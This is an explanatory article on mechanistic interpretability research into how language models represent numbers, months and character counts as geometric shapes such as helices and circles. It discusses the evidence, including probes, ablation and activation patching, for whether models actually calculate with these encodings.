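# Algebra and geometry tasks as tests of how language models represent mathematics

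## What is a geometric encoding in a language model?

A geometric encoding is an arrangement of a language model's activations in which distances, angles or order reflect those of the things represented. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and its activations are the long lists of numbers it computes to make each prediction. Researchers can record and compare these lists, which often form orderly patterns. For example, the activations for the seven days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, and those for the whole numbers follow a rising spiral.

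The word "geometry" has two meanings here. Plane geometry is the school subject that deals with triangles, circles and the angles between lines. The geometry of activations is the arrangement of a model's internal states relative to one another. *Capsule Lens* (2026) uses the name "neural geometry" for the study of how networks organise information in activation space. The shapes in a model's activations need not match the shapes in the problem. A model might use circles to add two numbers, although the problem mentions no figure, or answer a question about a triangle without any triangular structure in its activations.

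### From text to a point in space

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and gives the model only an index number for each. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B takes digits one at a time, as Levy and Geva (2024) point out in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*. A single token for 47 doesn't show the digits 4 and 7, so the model has to learn from its training text that the number contains four tens and seven units. Learning this takes time, and in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), a model with digit tokens reached 90% accuracy on two-digit operands 6.6 times sooner than one with whole-number tokens.

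The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and then revises that vector layer by layer. The standard description comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. (The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models.) They call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds a result to it, so information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it. For layer l,

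h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h is the activation, a is what the attention heads add and m is what the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, adds.

An attention head moves information between positions. In the prompt "37 + 8 =", heads at the equals sign can bring over what the model has computed at "37" and at "8". The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes the result through a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero, and adds a fixed vector scaled by the output back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. This whole computation is a single forward pass. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that researchers still use to study arithmetic, has a residual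 stream of 4,096 numbers and 28 layers, each with 16 attention heads and 16,384 MLP neurons.

Just as a list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, a list of 4,096 numbers, such as an activation in a language model, marks a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Distance and angle are calculated by the same formulas in both. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how researchers interpret such a space. One direction might represent "furriness", and the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the input as furry. Spaces of this size have room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than dimensions, so a model can represent more features than it has dimensions, though these features interfere with each other somewhat.

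In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argued against the older, stricter view that every concept has one such direction to itself. They looked for features that no rotation or shift can split into two parts that are either statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude could fail this test, since each may vary independently of the other. A circle passes because each horizontal coordinate allows at most two vertical ones. They found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

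### Four ways to encode the numbers 0 to 99

The simplest scheme gives each number its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. This makes it trivial to recognise a particular number or attach a memorised fact to it. But the scheme uses a hundred dimensions for a hundred numbers, and the distances between them don't reflect arithmetic, because 37 is exactly as far from 38 as from 90. To add, a model would need something like a table with an entry for each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers.

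The opposite extreme is to encode numbers along a single line. The number n sits n steps along one direction, so the larger of two numbers is always further along. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that the language model Qwen compares numbers mainly in this way. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) stresses that choosing the larger of two numbers is a different task from naming it exactly. A line is poorly suited to exact naming because a hundred numbers spread along it sit only about a hundredth of its length apart, so a little noise turns 45 into 44 or 46.

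Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) measured this weakness in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They fitted a line to GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99, and the fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.997, where 1 is exact). They then added numbers along that line, counting a sum as correct if the result was closer to the right answer than to any other number. For answers below 100, this method was correct less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was correct more than 80% of the time.

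Bending the line into a circle changes what a model can do with it. The number n now has two coordinates,

cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T)

where T is the period, the number of steps in one full turn. Researchers call such a pair of directions a Fourier feature. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), whose *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* studies how a model counts characters in a line of text, explain the gain. Fixed weights can stretch or shift a one-dimensional code, but they can rotate a two-dimensional one. Attention heads compare vectors by multiplying matching coordinates and summing. On a line this just multiplies the two numbers, and the product keeps growing with either of them. On a circle it gives the cosine of the angle between them, which peaks when they match.

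A longer period gives more numbers their own point on the circle but puts neighbours closer together. With T = 100, every whole number from 0 to 99 has its own point, but neighbours are only 3.6 degrees apart, and 99 is next to 0. With T = 10, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, but 7, 17 and 27 share one point. The circle with T = 10 represents only the remainder after division by ten, which for whole numbers is the last digit. It therefore suits modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed value as hours do at 12. For example, 7 + 8 is 5 modulo 10, because 15 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by ten.

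Several circles together avoid most of this trade-off, because the short periods separate neighbouring numbers and the long one gives the rough size. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a line plus circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, which they call a generalised helix, describes the number activations of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B well. The helix needs nine coordinates, where the first scheme needed a hundred. The three short periods stood out in GPT-J's activations, while Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base ten.

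Other models also have these short periods. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported Fourier features in the number embeddings, the vectors with which processing starts, of several pretrained models. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and even in GloVe, a set of word vectors that predates transformers. The same periods appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. Engineers also build such features in by hand. The number encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) has circles whose periods are powers of ten, with separate signals for size and sign.

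Levy and Geva describe a similar scheme, with one circle for each decimal digit. The two schemes represent the units in the same way but differ at the tens. On a tens-digit circle, all the numbers from 30 to 39 share a point and 40 jumps to the next one, whereas on a circle of period 100 the angle increases slightly with each number.

### Adding 8 to 37 by rotation

On a circle of period T, adding 1 to a number rotates its point by 360/T degrees, so 37 is at 37 × 360/T degrees, minus any full turns. Adding 8 rotates the point by another 8 × 360/T degrees.

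| Period | Angle of 37 | Turn for + 8 | Angle after the turn | What the new angle records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° (four full turns) | 180° | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | the sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | the last digit is 5 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 28.8° | 162° | the sum is 45, if the angle is exact |

The short circles reduce how precisely the long one must be read. They leave only 5, 15, 25, ..., 95, which lie 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 100, so a reading there can be off by almost 18 degrees and still pick out 45. Without the short circles, an error of 1.8 degrees would be enough to give the wrong answer. The long circle also removes the need for a separate carrying step, because it passes from the thirties into the forties in the same turn. With one circle per digit, the tens circle would have to move one extra step whenever the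 units added up to ten or more.

To carry out a rotation a model can use the addition formulas of school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On the circle of period 10, 37 has coordinates (−0.309, −0.951) and 8 has (0.309, −0.951). The formulas give (−1, 0) for their sum, which is the point for 5. If the second number were always 8, its sine and cosine would be constants, and a fixed set of weights could compute the result. When both numbers vary, the model has to multiply one varying quantity by another, which no weighted sum can do. The nonlinear MLP neurons are one place where this multiplication could happen. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that language models use identities like these but could not isolate the step inside GPT-J.

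### Finding a shape and interpreting it

Researchers can't see a circle by inspecting activations with 4,096 dimensions, so they usually train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts some quantity from the activations. For each digit of a number, Levy and Geva's probe learned two directions whose coordinates should match the digit's position on a circle. They trained it on 1,800 numbers and tested it on 200 others. In base ten, it recovered every digit correctly for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases, accuracy stayed below about 20%, and a probe that used a single circle for the whole value was correct less than 1% of the time. These results show that a probe can recover base-ten digits from the activations, but not whether the model uses them.

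A manifold is the smooth curve or surface on which activations lie. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold because one quantity, the angle, fixes the position on it, even though it takes two dimensions to draw. Researchers observe a finite set of points and draw the curve through them, so the stretches in between may not represent anything. There is some evidence of regularity for numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a curve without using any number ending in 3, and the missing numbers then fell roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. This is little evidence about whether a point between 37 and 38 represents 37.5. For weekdays, by contrast, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an early activation of Llama-3.1-8B steadily round the weekday circle and found that the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between.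 They conclude that the circle works more like seven separate states than a continuous dial.

### Does the model calculate with the shape?

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) opens with the question "Does structure in representations imply structure in computation?" A model may use the circles and lines in its representations to calculate, for example by rotating a circle to reach the answer. Or the shapes may be there for some other reason, such as the statistics of the training text, while the model gets the answer another way. Both happen, and Llama-3.1-8B provides an example of the second. It represents the months on a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it works out six months after August by ordinary addition, as 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February.

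The difference matters because a correct account of a model's method would predict its errors. If a model added along a line, its wrong answers should mostly be close to the right one. When Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B sums of several numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers differed from the right one in a single digit, often not the last. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. Close numbers weren't harder to compare, either. The model chose wrongly 6% of the time when two numbers differed only in the units digit, and 8% when they differed only in the hundreds digit. These errors are evidence against a purely linear encoding, but not specifically for a circular one, since any code that stores digits separately could produce them.

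GPT-J's mistakes provide a sharper test of the helix. Numbers that differ by ten, such as 45 and 55, sit at the same point on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, so the model's wrong answers should tend to be off by ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. They rejected forgotten carries as an explanation, because answers that were ten too low were no more common when adding the units digits required a carry. The errors more likely arise in the last stage, where the model turns its activation into scores for possible answers. Those scores rise and fall with a period of ten, which also boosts the numbers ten above and ten below the right answer.

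## What did the study of character counting find?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, tracks its position in a line of text with a curve in its activations. It detects the end of the line by rotating that curve against another. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic first published this result in October 2025, and it remains one of the most detailed accounts of a language model calculating with a geometric encoding.

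### The task

Much of the text that models train on, such as source code, old emails and court rulings, has lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the maximum the document allows and the length of the next word. The input doesn't include these numbers directly, because the model receives only an index number for each token, and tokens differ in length.

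Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones at the last word boundary within a fixed width. They used widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted the breaks with high probability.

Gurnee and colleagues use a three-line passage, with lines limited to 50 characters, as their main example. Its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line first. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46 characters.

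The team first tried to find the mechanism with only probes and activation patching, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They had more success with a dictionary of 10 million features, which are directions in the activations that a separate training procedure extracts without a researcher specifying what to look for. Ten of these features tracked the position in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and features for later positions covered wider ranges.

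### A curve for the count

In most positions, two of the ten features were active at once, one fading as the next grew stronger, which suggested that the underlying activations followed a smooth curve. To find this curve, the team averaged Haiku's early activations over all tokens with the same character count, giving one average for each count from 1 to 150. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among the averages. In this six-dimensional subspace, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions.

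A linear probe also recovered the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). Such a probe can read any curve that rises steadily in some direction, as a helix does along its axis, so this result doesn't show that the encoding is a straight line. The curve describes average activations, and single activations are noisier. Classifiers trained to identify the exact count were typically off by five characters.

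The curve also has ripples. Nearby counts have similar activations, counts further apart have activations that point in partly opposite directions, and counts further apart still have slightly similar activations again. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the ripples to a shortage of dimensions. Ideally, each count's activation would be similar to those of its close neighbours and perpendicular to all the others, but that takes about as many dimensions as there are counts. The best approximation in a few dimensions has ripples like these. The researchers also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest, and the points settled into a similar rippled curve.

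Two interventions tested whether Haiku uses the curve. In the first, the team ablated the count subspace in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. In the second, they replaced the count in the aluminum passage by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. They repeated this for a range of counts, and the model's line-break predictions changed accordingly, even when they altered only the six dimensions of the subspace. The substitution is better evidence than the ablation because it moved the model's estimate to a chosen value, while the ablation could have harmed line breaking through general damage.

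Attention heads in the first two layers build the curve. Five heads in the first layer each roughly estimate the character count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by an average of about four characters per token, then correcting for unusually long or short tokens. Each head covers a different part of the line, and its output lies almost along a straight ray, but the sum of the five outputs forms a curve. The count read from that sum has an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with eleven heads from both layers.

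### Comparing the count with the line width

The token that ends a line has its own curve, which encodes the line's width. To compute how much room is left, the model uses attention heads to compare the character count at the current token with the width at an earlier line break. An attention head multiplies the current activation by one matrix of weights to produce a query, and each earlier activation by another matrix to produce a key. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's token.

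Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions for character counts and line widths using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In the residual stream, the similarity is highest when the count and width are equal, but it is still only about 0.25. The weights of what the team calls a boundary head transform these directions so that the similarity peaks at about 1, where the count is slightly smaller than the width. In effect, the head rotates one curve until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. It therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

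One boundary head's output is ambiguous because it is similar with 5 characters left and with 17, so Haiku combines several heads with different offsets. In one layer, one head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, another's between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15. Each output is close to a straight line, but together they trace an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions that gives a precise distance to the edge. The team repeated the ablation and substitution on this two-dimensional subspace, and again changed the model's line breaks.

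### Why one dimension is not enough

Suppose Haiku stored the count i and the width k on two straight lines, which fixed weights can only stretch or shift. The attention score would then have the form

(a·i + b)(c·k + d)

where a, b, c and d are constants. For any given count, this is a straight-line function of the width. It is largest at one end of the range of widths and can't peak at the width just above the count.

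If the two quantities lie on circles instead, each character corresponds to an angle ω, and the head can rotate one circle by the equivalent of ε characters. The score becomes

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

This depends only on the difference between width and count, and peaks when ε characters remain. The same weights therefore work for lines of 40 or 140 characters.

Gurnee and colleagues give resolution as a second reason for the curve. To keep 150 counts distinguishable on a straight line, a model would need much larger activations for high counts than for low ones. Transformers rescale their activations, which removes much of that difference. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while activations stay about the same size, and each extra dimension gives it more room to bend.

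This kind of comparison requires the head's weights to slide the curve along itself, so that 42 moves to where 45 was and 92 to where 95 was. No fixed matrix can do that for most strongly bent curves, but one exists for curves made of Fourier features. Haiku's curve is close to this type, since Fourier features capture at most 10% less of its variance than the best possible set of the same number of directions.

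A head's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, so one head can't add much curvature by itself. After finding one boundary head, the team therefore predicted there had to be others, and then found them.

The argument about rotation applies when a model compares quantities through attention scores. If a head instead copied the width to the current token, the model could subtract the count from it with an ordinary weighted sum, and straight lines would be enough to represent both quantities. So whether a model needs a curve to compare two numbers depends on the method it uses as well as on the quantities.

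### Deciding whether the next word fits

Near the end of its computation, Haiku has to combine the number of characters remaining with the length of the word it is about to write. Gurnee and colleagues took activations from about 90% of the way through the model and averaged them for each value of the two quantities from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

Placing the two quantities at right angles makes it easy to decide whether the word fits. Each pair of values has its own point, and a plane separates the pairs where the word fits from those where it doesn't. If both quantities increased along the same direction, 8 characters left and a 3-character word would give the same sum as 3 characters left and an 8-character word, although the word fits only in the first case.

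On real text, the plane the team derived from the averages had an AUC of 0.91. Given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the plane ranks them correctly 91% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Some of the errors arise because Haiku can't always predict the next word. The result shows that Haiku represents the information in a convenient form, but it is weaker evidence that Haiku uses it than the substitutions earlier in the process, because it measures how well the researchers' own plane classifies the cases. The team thinks this step must also involve more than the plane, for example to handle words that take several tokens.

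### Character sequences that mislead the counter

If a few attention heads measure the line from the last line break, then text that draws their attention elsewhere should disrupt the count. The team found that these heads sometimes attend to the string "@@", a delimiter in programmers' change logs, where it can make sense to start counting from it. When the team inserted "@@" into the aluminum passage, where it has no such function, the heads attended to it, which disrupted the prediction of a line break.

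To check that this wasn't just the effect of odd characters, Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 different two-character strings at the same places. Haiku had originally given the line break a probability of 0.79, and with most strings a line break was still the top prediction. A few strings disrupted the prediction much more, mostly ones that occur in code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". The more a string diverted the counting heads' attention, the more it tended to lower the probability of a line break. The string "@@" also caused Haiku to make errors when the model was asked directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. Predicting an error from a mechanism before observing it is good evidence for the mechanism, but here it supports the account of where the heads attend more than the exact shape of the curve.

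### Do other models count in the same way?

Line breaking is common in training text, and even very small models learn it. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the mechanism was so clear because Haiku does this task so well. They suggest that researchers looking for general mechanisms should study tasks like this one, which are natural for a language model, rather than tasks of theoretical interest.

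Sinii and Balagansky (2026) found some support for this in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, where they repeated part of the study on models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and compared several families of models. The GPT-2 models predicted 12% to 20% of the line breaks correctly, while the Gemma 2 models predicted 71% to 78%. Size didn't explain the difference, since the largest GPT-2 model reached 20% and the much smaller Pythia-410m reached 64%. They think the training text matters more.

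The models that were better at breaking lines mostly had a clearer geometric representation of the character count. A linear probe for the count reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.85 in Qwen3-8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2, whose curve was also less orderly. Gemma-3-4B fits this pattern less well, because its R² was only 0.49 although its family breaks lines about as well as the others.

The models also differed from Haiku. Three directions captured 94% to 98% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, and the count was easiest to read several layers later than in Haiku. The curve made one turn in about 155 characters, slightly more than the length of a line, so these data can't show whether the encoding would repeat after a full turn, as a Fourier feature does. Sinii and Balagansky also didn't intervene on the activations, so their results don't show whether the models use the curve.

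Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did intervene on a model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They too found a helix, in three dimensions that explained 96.8% of the variance. Ablating those dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while ablating three random dimensions had little effect.

Todd and colleagues then trained Llama to bring its activations closer to a perfect helix, without correcting its predictions. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks. The cleaner helix alone doesn't explain this improvement. When they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Ordinary training also reduced the error the most while hardly changing the helix. Llama therefore seems to need the helix for this task, but most of its errors are caused by something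 other than the helix's imperfect shape.

Another model has attention heads similar to the boundary heads. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words. Three attention heads in one layer responded more and more strongly as the end of the sentence approached. The team then gave the model random strings of equal length. In these heads, the target length and the current position lay on two curves, which lined up where the position equaled the target. When the team replaced the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with those from shorter strings, the model predicted that the next string would end sooner.

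Dunefsky and colleagues also searched a large collection of text for places where the activations matched the heads' countdown signal, and found matches near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. Two of the three authors had worked on the Haiku study, so their work is not a fully independent confirmation. The intervention shows that the model uses the stored length, but the evidence for the matching curves is observational.

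Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, tracked both the curve and the behaviour while training a small transformer to break lines at one fixed width. The counting curve appeared fairly suddenly, when the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Ablating the count subspace had no effect early in training, but did more and more harm as the curve took shape.

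### Brackets, indentation, tables and the size of numbers

All these studies concern the length of text. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examines four other tasks involving ordered quantities: how deeply brackets are nested, how far Python code is indented, which row and column of a table a token is in, and how large a number is. Bassi and Tomar used Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. As in the Haiku study, they averaged the activations for each value and counted the directions needed to describe the averages.

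| Quantity | Values | Directions for 90% of the variance | Best probe result on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0–10 | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Table column | 0–8 | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Indentation | 0–5 | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Table row | 0–14 | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Size of a number, in powers of ten | 0–8 | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that a clean one-dimensional curve forms when the quantity can be read from the token itself, and that quantities which depend on context or meaning have more complicated encodings. The bracket results support this only weakly. An opening bracket looks the same at any depth, so the token alone can't determine how deeply it is nested. The probe was over 99% correct on its training data but only 53% to 57% correct on new text, and they suspect that it relied on which bracket characters tend to occur at which depth.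 In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 stood apart, and one such outlier is enough to put most of the variance in a single direction without any curve.

Even a clean result of this kind would differ from the one in Haiku. If one direction holds over 90% of the variance, the averages lie close to a straight line, whereas capturing 95% of the variance in Haiku's character count took six directions. A straight line doesn't allow the rotation that Haiku's boundary heads perform.

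Bassi and Tomar also measured how much each attention head rearranges the distances between the averages, on a scale where 0 means the pattern of distances stays the same. For indentation, the highest score was 0.80 in Qwen3-4B, against 0.21 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models, and Qwen's high-scoring heads kept the levels in order. For the size of numbers, Qwen's highest score was almost as large (0.72), but the heads scrambled the order. The measure uses only one set of averages, so it can't show whether a head lines up two quantities to compare them.

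The study tested the subspaces by replacing a token's three main directions with those of a token that had a different value. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while replacing random directions had no effect. The test shows where the information is, but it measures the probe's answers rather than the model's, so it does not show whether any of the three models uses these encodings.

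The poor result for the size of numbers doesn't rule out an orderly encoding of numbers either. Bassi and Tomar gave all numbers from 10 to 99 one label and those from 100 to 999 another. If a model encodes the last digit on a circle, averaging over such a group largely cancels the circle out, so this method would miss it.

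## What evidence shows that a model uses an encoding?

The table lists six kinds of evidence that a language model uses an encoding, from weakest to strongest. To show that the model calculates with the encoding, researchers have to change the activations, trace which parts of the model process them, or predict behaviour they haven't yet observed.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
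|---|---|---|
| A probe recovers the quantity | The activations contain the information | Whether any later layer uses it |
| The classes that the task needs are separable | A later layer could tell them apart with a simple weighted sum | Whether any layer does |
| Ablating the encoding harms the task and little else | The task depends on something in that subspace | What the model does with it |
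| Changing the encoding changes the answer as predicted | The encoding acts as the value of that quantity | How the model gets from the value to the answer |
| Named attention heads or neurons compute with the encoding | The steps of the calculation in those components | How much of the work other components do |
| The account predicts errors or behaviour on new tasks | The account holds beyond the cases that suggested it | Whether a rival account predicts the same |

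The order is only a guide, because much depends on the controls. A careful ablation can be worth more than a loose patching experiment.

### Fourier spikes and separable classes

Finding periods of 2, 5 and 10 in a model's number embeddings is weak evidence that the model uses them for arithmetic. Fu and colleagues also found these periods in GloVe word vectors and in counts of how often each number occurs in text, even though a list of counts can't do arithmetic. The counts rise and fall with a period of ten because people write round numbers more often than others.

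To find the periods, the team took the embeddings e(n) of the numbers 0 to 999 and computed their Fourier transform, which compares them with a wave of period T:

F(T) = (1/√N) Σ e(n) · exp(−2πin/T)

Here N is 1,000 and the sum runs over all the numbers. The squared length of F(T) is the power at that period, and a spike is a period with clearly more power than its neighbours.

Finding the last digit of a number takes more than a spike. The numbers ending in 7 should lie in a region of their own, so that a later layer can separate them from the rest. Fu and colleagues tested this with a linear probe that predicts n mod T, the remainder after dividing n by T. They scored it with Cohen's kappa,

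κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

which, as a percentage, is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe, whatever the period. They trained three networks on the same 10 billion tokens of web text: a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet (a recent type of recurrent network) and an LSTM (an older type). All three had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, as did the raw counts, but the probe scores differed sharply.

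| System | κ for T = 2 | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| Raw counts of each number | chance | chance |

A score of 85 for T = 10 means the probe gave the right last digit for about 87% of the numbers. The LSTM had even more power at period 10 than the transformer, but the probe learned nothing useful from the LSTM.

A theorem in the same paper explains how this can happen. If the numbers are grouped by their remainder, the variance between the groups' averages is exactly Φ_T/N, where Φ_T is the total power at period T and at the shorter waves that fit into T a whole number of times. If Φ_T is zero, all the groups have the same average, and the probe, which learns from differences between averages, can't do better than chance. A nonzero Φ_T is therefore necessary for the probe to succeed, but it isn't sufficient,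 because Φ_T doesn't measure how widely the numbers in each group are spread.

To prove this second part, Fu and colleagues place every number on a line by the rule

e(n) = A·r + B·m

where r is the remainder and m is how many whole times T goes into n. For T = 5, the number 13 has r = 3 and m = 2.

This example uses the numbers 0 to 24, with T = 5 and A = 1. If B is 0.1, the numbers with remainder 0 lie between 0 and 0.4, those with remainder 1 between 1 and 1.4, and so on, so four cuts separate the five groups. If B is 5, the numbers with remainder 0 lie at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, with members of every other group between them. A linear classifier can only divide the line into five stretches, one for each remainder, and the best division gets 9 of the 25 numbers right, or 36%, compared with 20% for guessing. For the numbers 0 to 999 and a period of 10, the limit is 10.9%, compared with 10%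 for guessing. Yet in the first example Φ_5 is 50 whether B is 0.1 or 5, because B moves all the group averages by the same amount.

With B = 5, e(n) is n, and an ordinary number line has some power at every period without a peak at 5. The construction therefore proves the point for power, but the LSTM is the better example of a visible spike that doesn't help. A spike reflects averages over the 100 numbers that share a last digit, but a probe has to classify each number separately. In the LSTM, the representations of numbers within each group varied so much that the groups overlapped. Adding residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, raised the scores to 85 for T = 2 and 39 for T = 10.

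The training text matters as well as the architecture. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to how often each number occurs, the transformer's spikes remained but its probe scores fell to chance. When they moved runs of numbers between documents, which kept the numbers in order but broke their link with the surrounding words, the probe score for period 10 fell from 85 to 29. So number frequencies alone produce spikes, while separable groups depend on the contexts in which numbers occur. Pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters had both spikes and separable groups, with nearly perfect probes for periods 2, 5 and 10.

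Separable groups make a calculation easier, but they don't show that the model performs it. One hint that they help is that the transformer trained on the original text later learned to add six- and nine-digit numbers much faster than the one trained on random numbers. But the two models also differed in everything else they had learned about numbers, so the groups may not be the cause.

A model doesn't always need such groups in its embeddings. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens, the probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect. The team thinks this is because each output token is then a sum modulo 1,000, which forces the model to learn remainders. When each number fit into one token, the probes stayed near chance, although one of the models learned to add pairs it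 hadn't seen. That model may have formed the groups in later layers, which a probe of the embeddings would miss.

### Circles from word statistics

An orderly circle is more impressive than a spike, but it can also arise without any calculation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle of months from how often the names of months occur near each other. They start from word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn only from such co-occurrences. For words i and j, these models in effect work from a table with entries of about

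log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

where P_ij is how often the two words occur together and P_i and P_j are how often each occurs at all. The embeddings capture the table's main patterns of variation, its leading eigenvectors.

In real text, the entry for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January goes with March about as strongly as June goes with August. Each row of the table is therefore the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are cosine and sine waves, and the longest wave that fits the year gives month x the coordinates

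cos(2πx/12) and sin(2πx/12)

multiplied by a constant. This is a circle in calendar order. Shorter waves also appear, but more weakly, if the link between two months fades smoothly with the time between them. The predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model.

For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the same reasoning gives a curved line with ripples. Karkada and colleagues offer this as an explanation for rippled curves in language models generally, including the one Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts. The explanation is less convincing for character counts, since they aren't words that can occur near other words.

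The circle of months also persisted when the researchers removed every sentence that mentions two months, so it doesn't depend on a few sentences that list the months in order. Their explanation is that many other words vary with the season, so the words used near each month still reflect its position in the year.

Word2vec has this circle and does no calendar arithmetic, so finding the circle in a language model is very little evidence that the model uses it for such arithmetic. The model may still use it, since it could acquire the circle from word statistics and then learn to rotate it. Only experiments on the model's calculations can settle whether it does this.

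### Removing the encoding

Suppose a probe or a plot has identified a plane in which numbers form a circle. To ablate it, a researcher replaces the part of each activation that lies in the plane with its average:

h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − h̄)

Here h is the activation, h̄ is the average activation, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the plane. The part of the activation outside the plane stays the same. If the model then fails at addition but still writes normal prose, addition depends on something in that plane.

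Removal experiments need good controls. Todd and colleagues compared removing their helix with removing three random dimensions, which rules out the possibility that any small change breaks the model. This test is fairly easy to pass, though, because three random directions out of 4,096 contain very little of the variation in the activations. A harder test would remove other directions that contain as much variation as the helix.

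A negative result is hard to interpret, because the model may also store the information elsewhere. A positive result doesn't show that the model uses the circle as a circle. The plane could contain other information that the task needs, or the model could treat the points on the circle as ten separate labels and never use the angles between them. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher has to put a different value in the plane and see how the model's output changes.

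### Changing the encoding

Activation patching does this by copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, treat it as the reference test for causal claims and write the effect as

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

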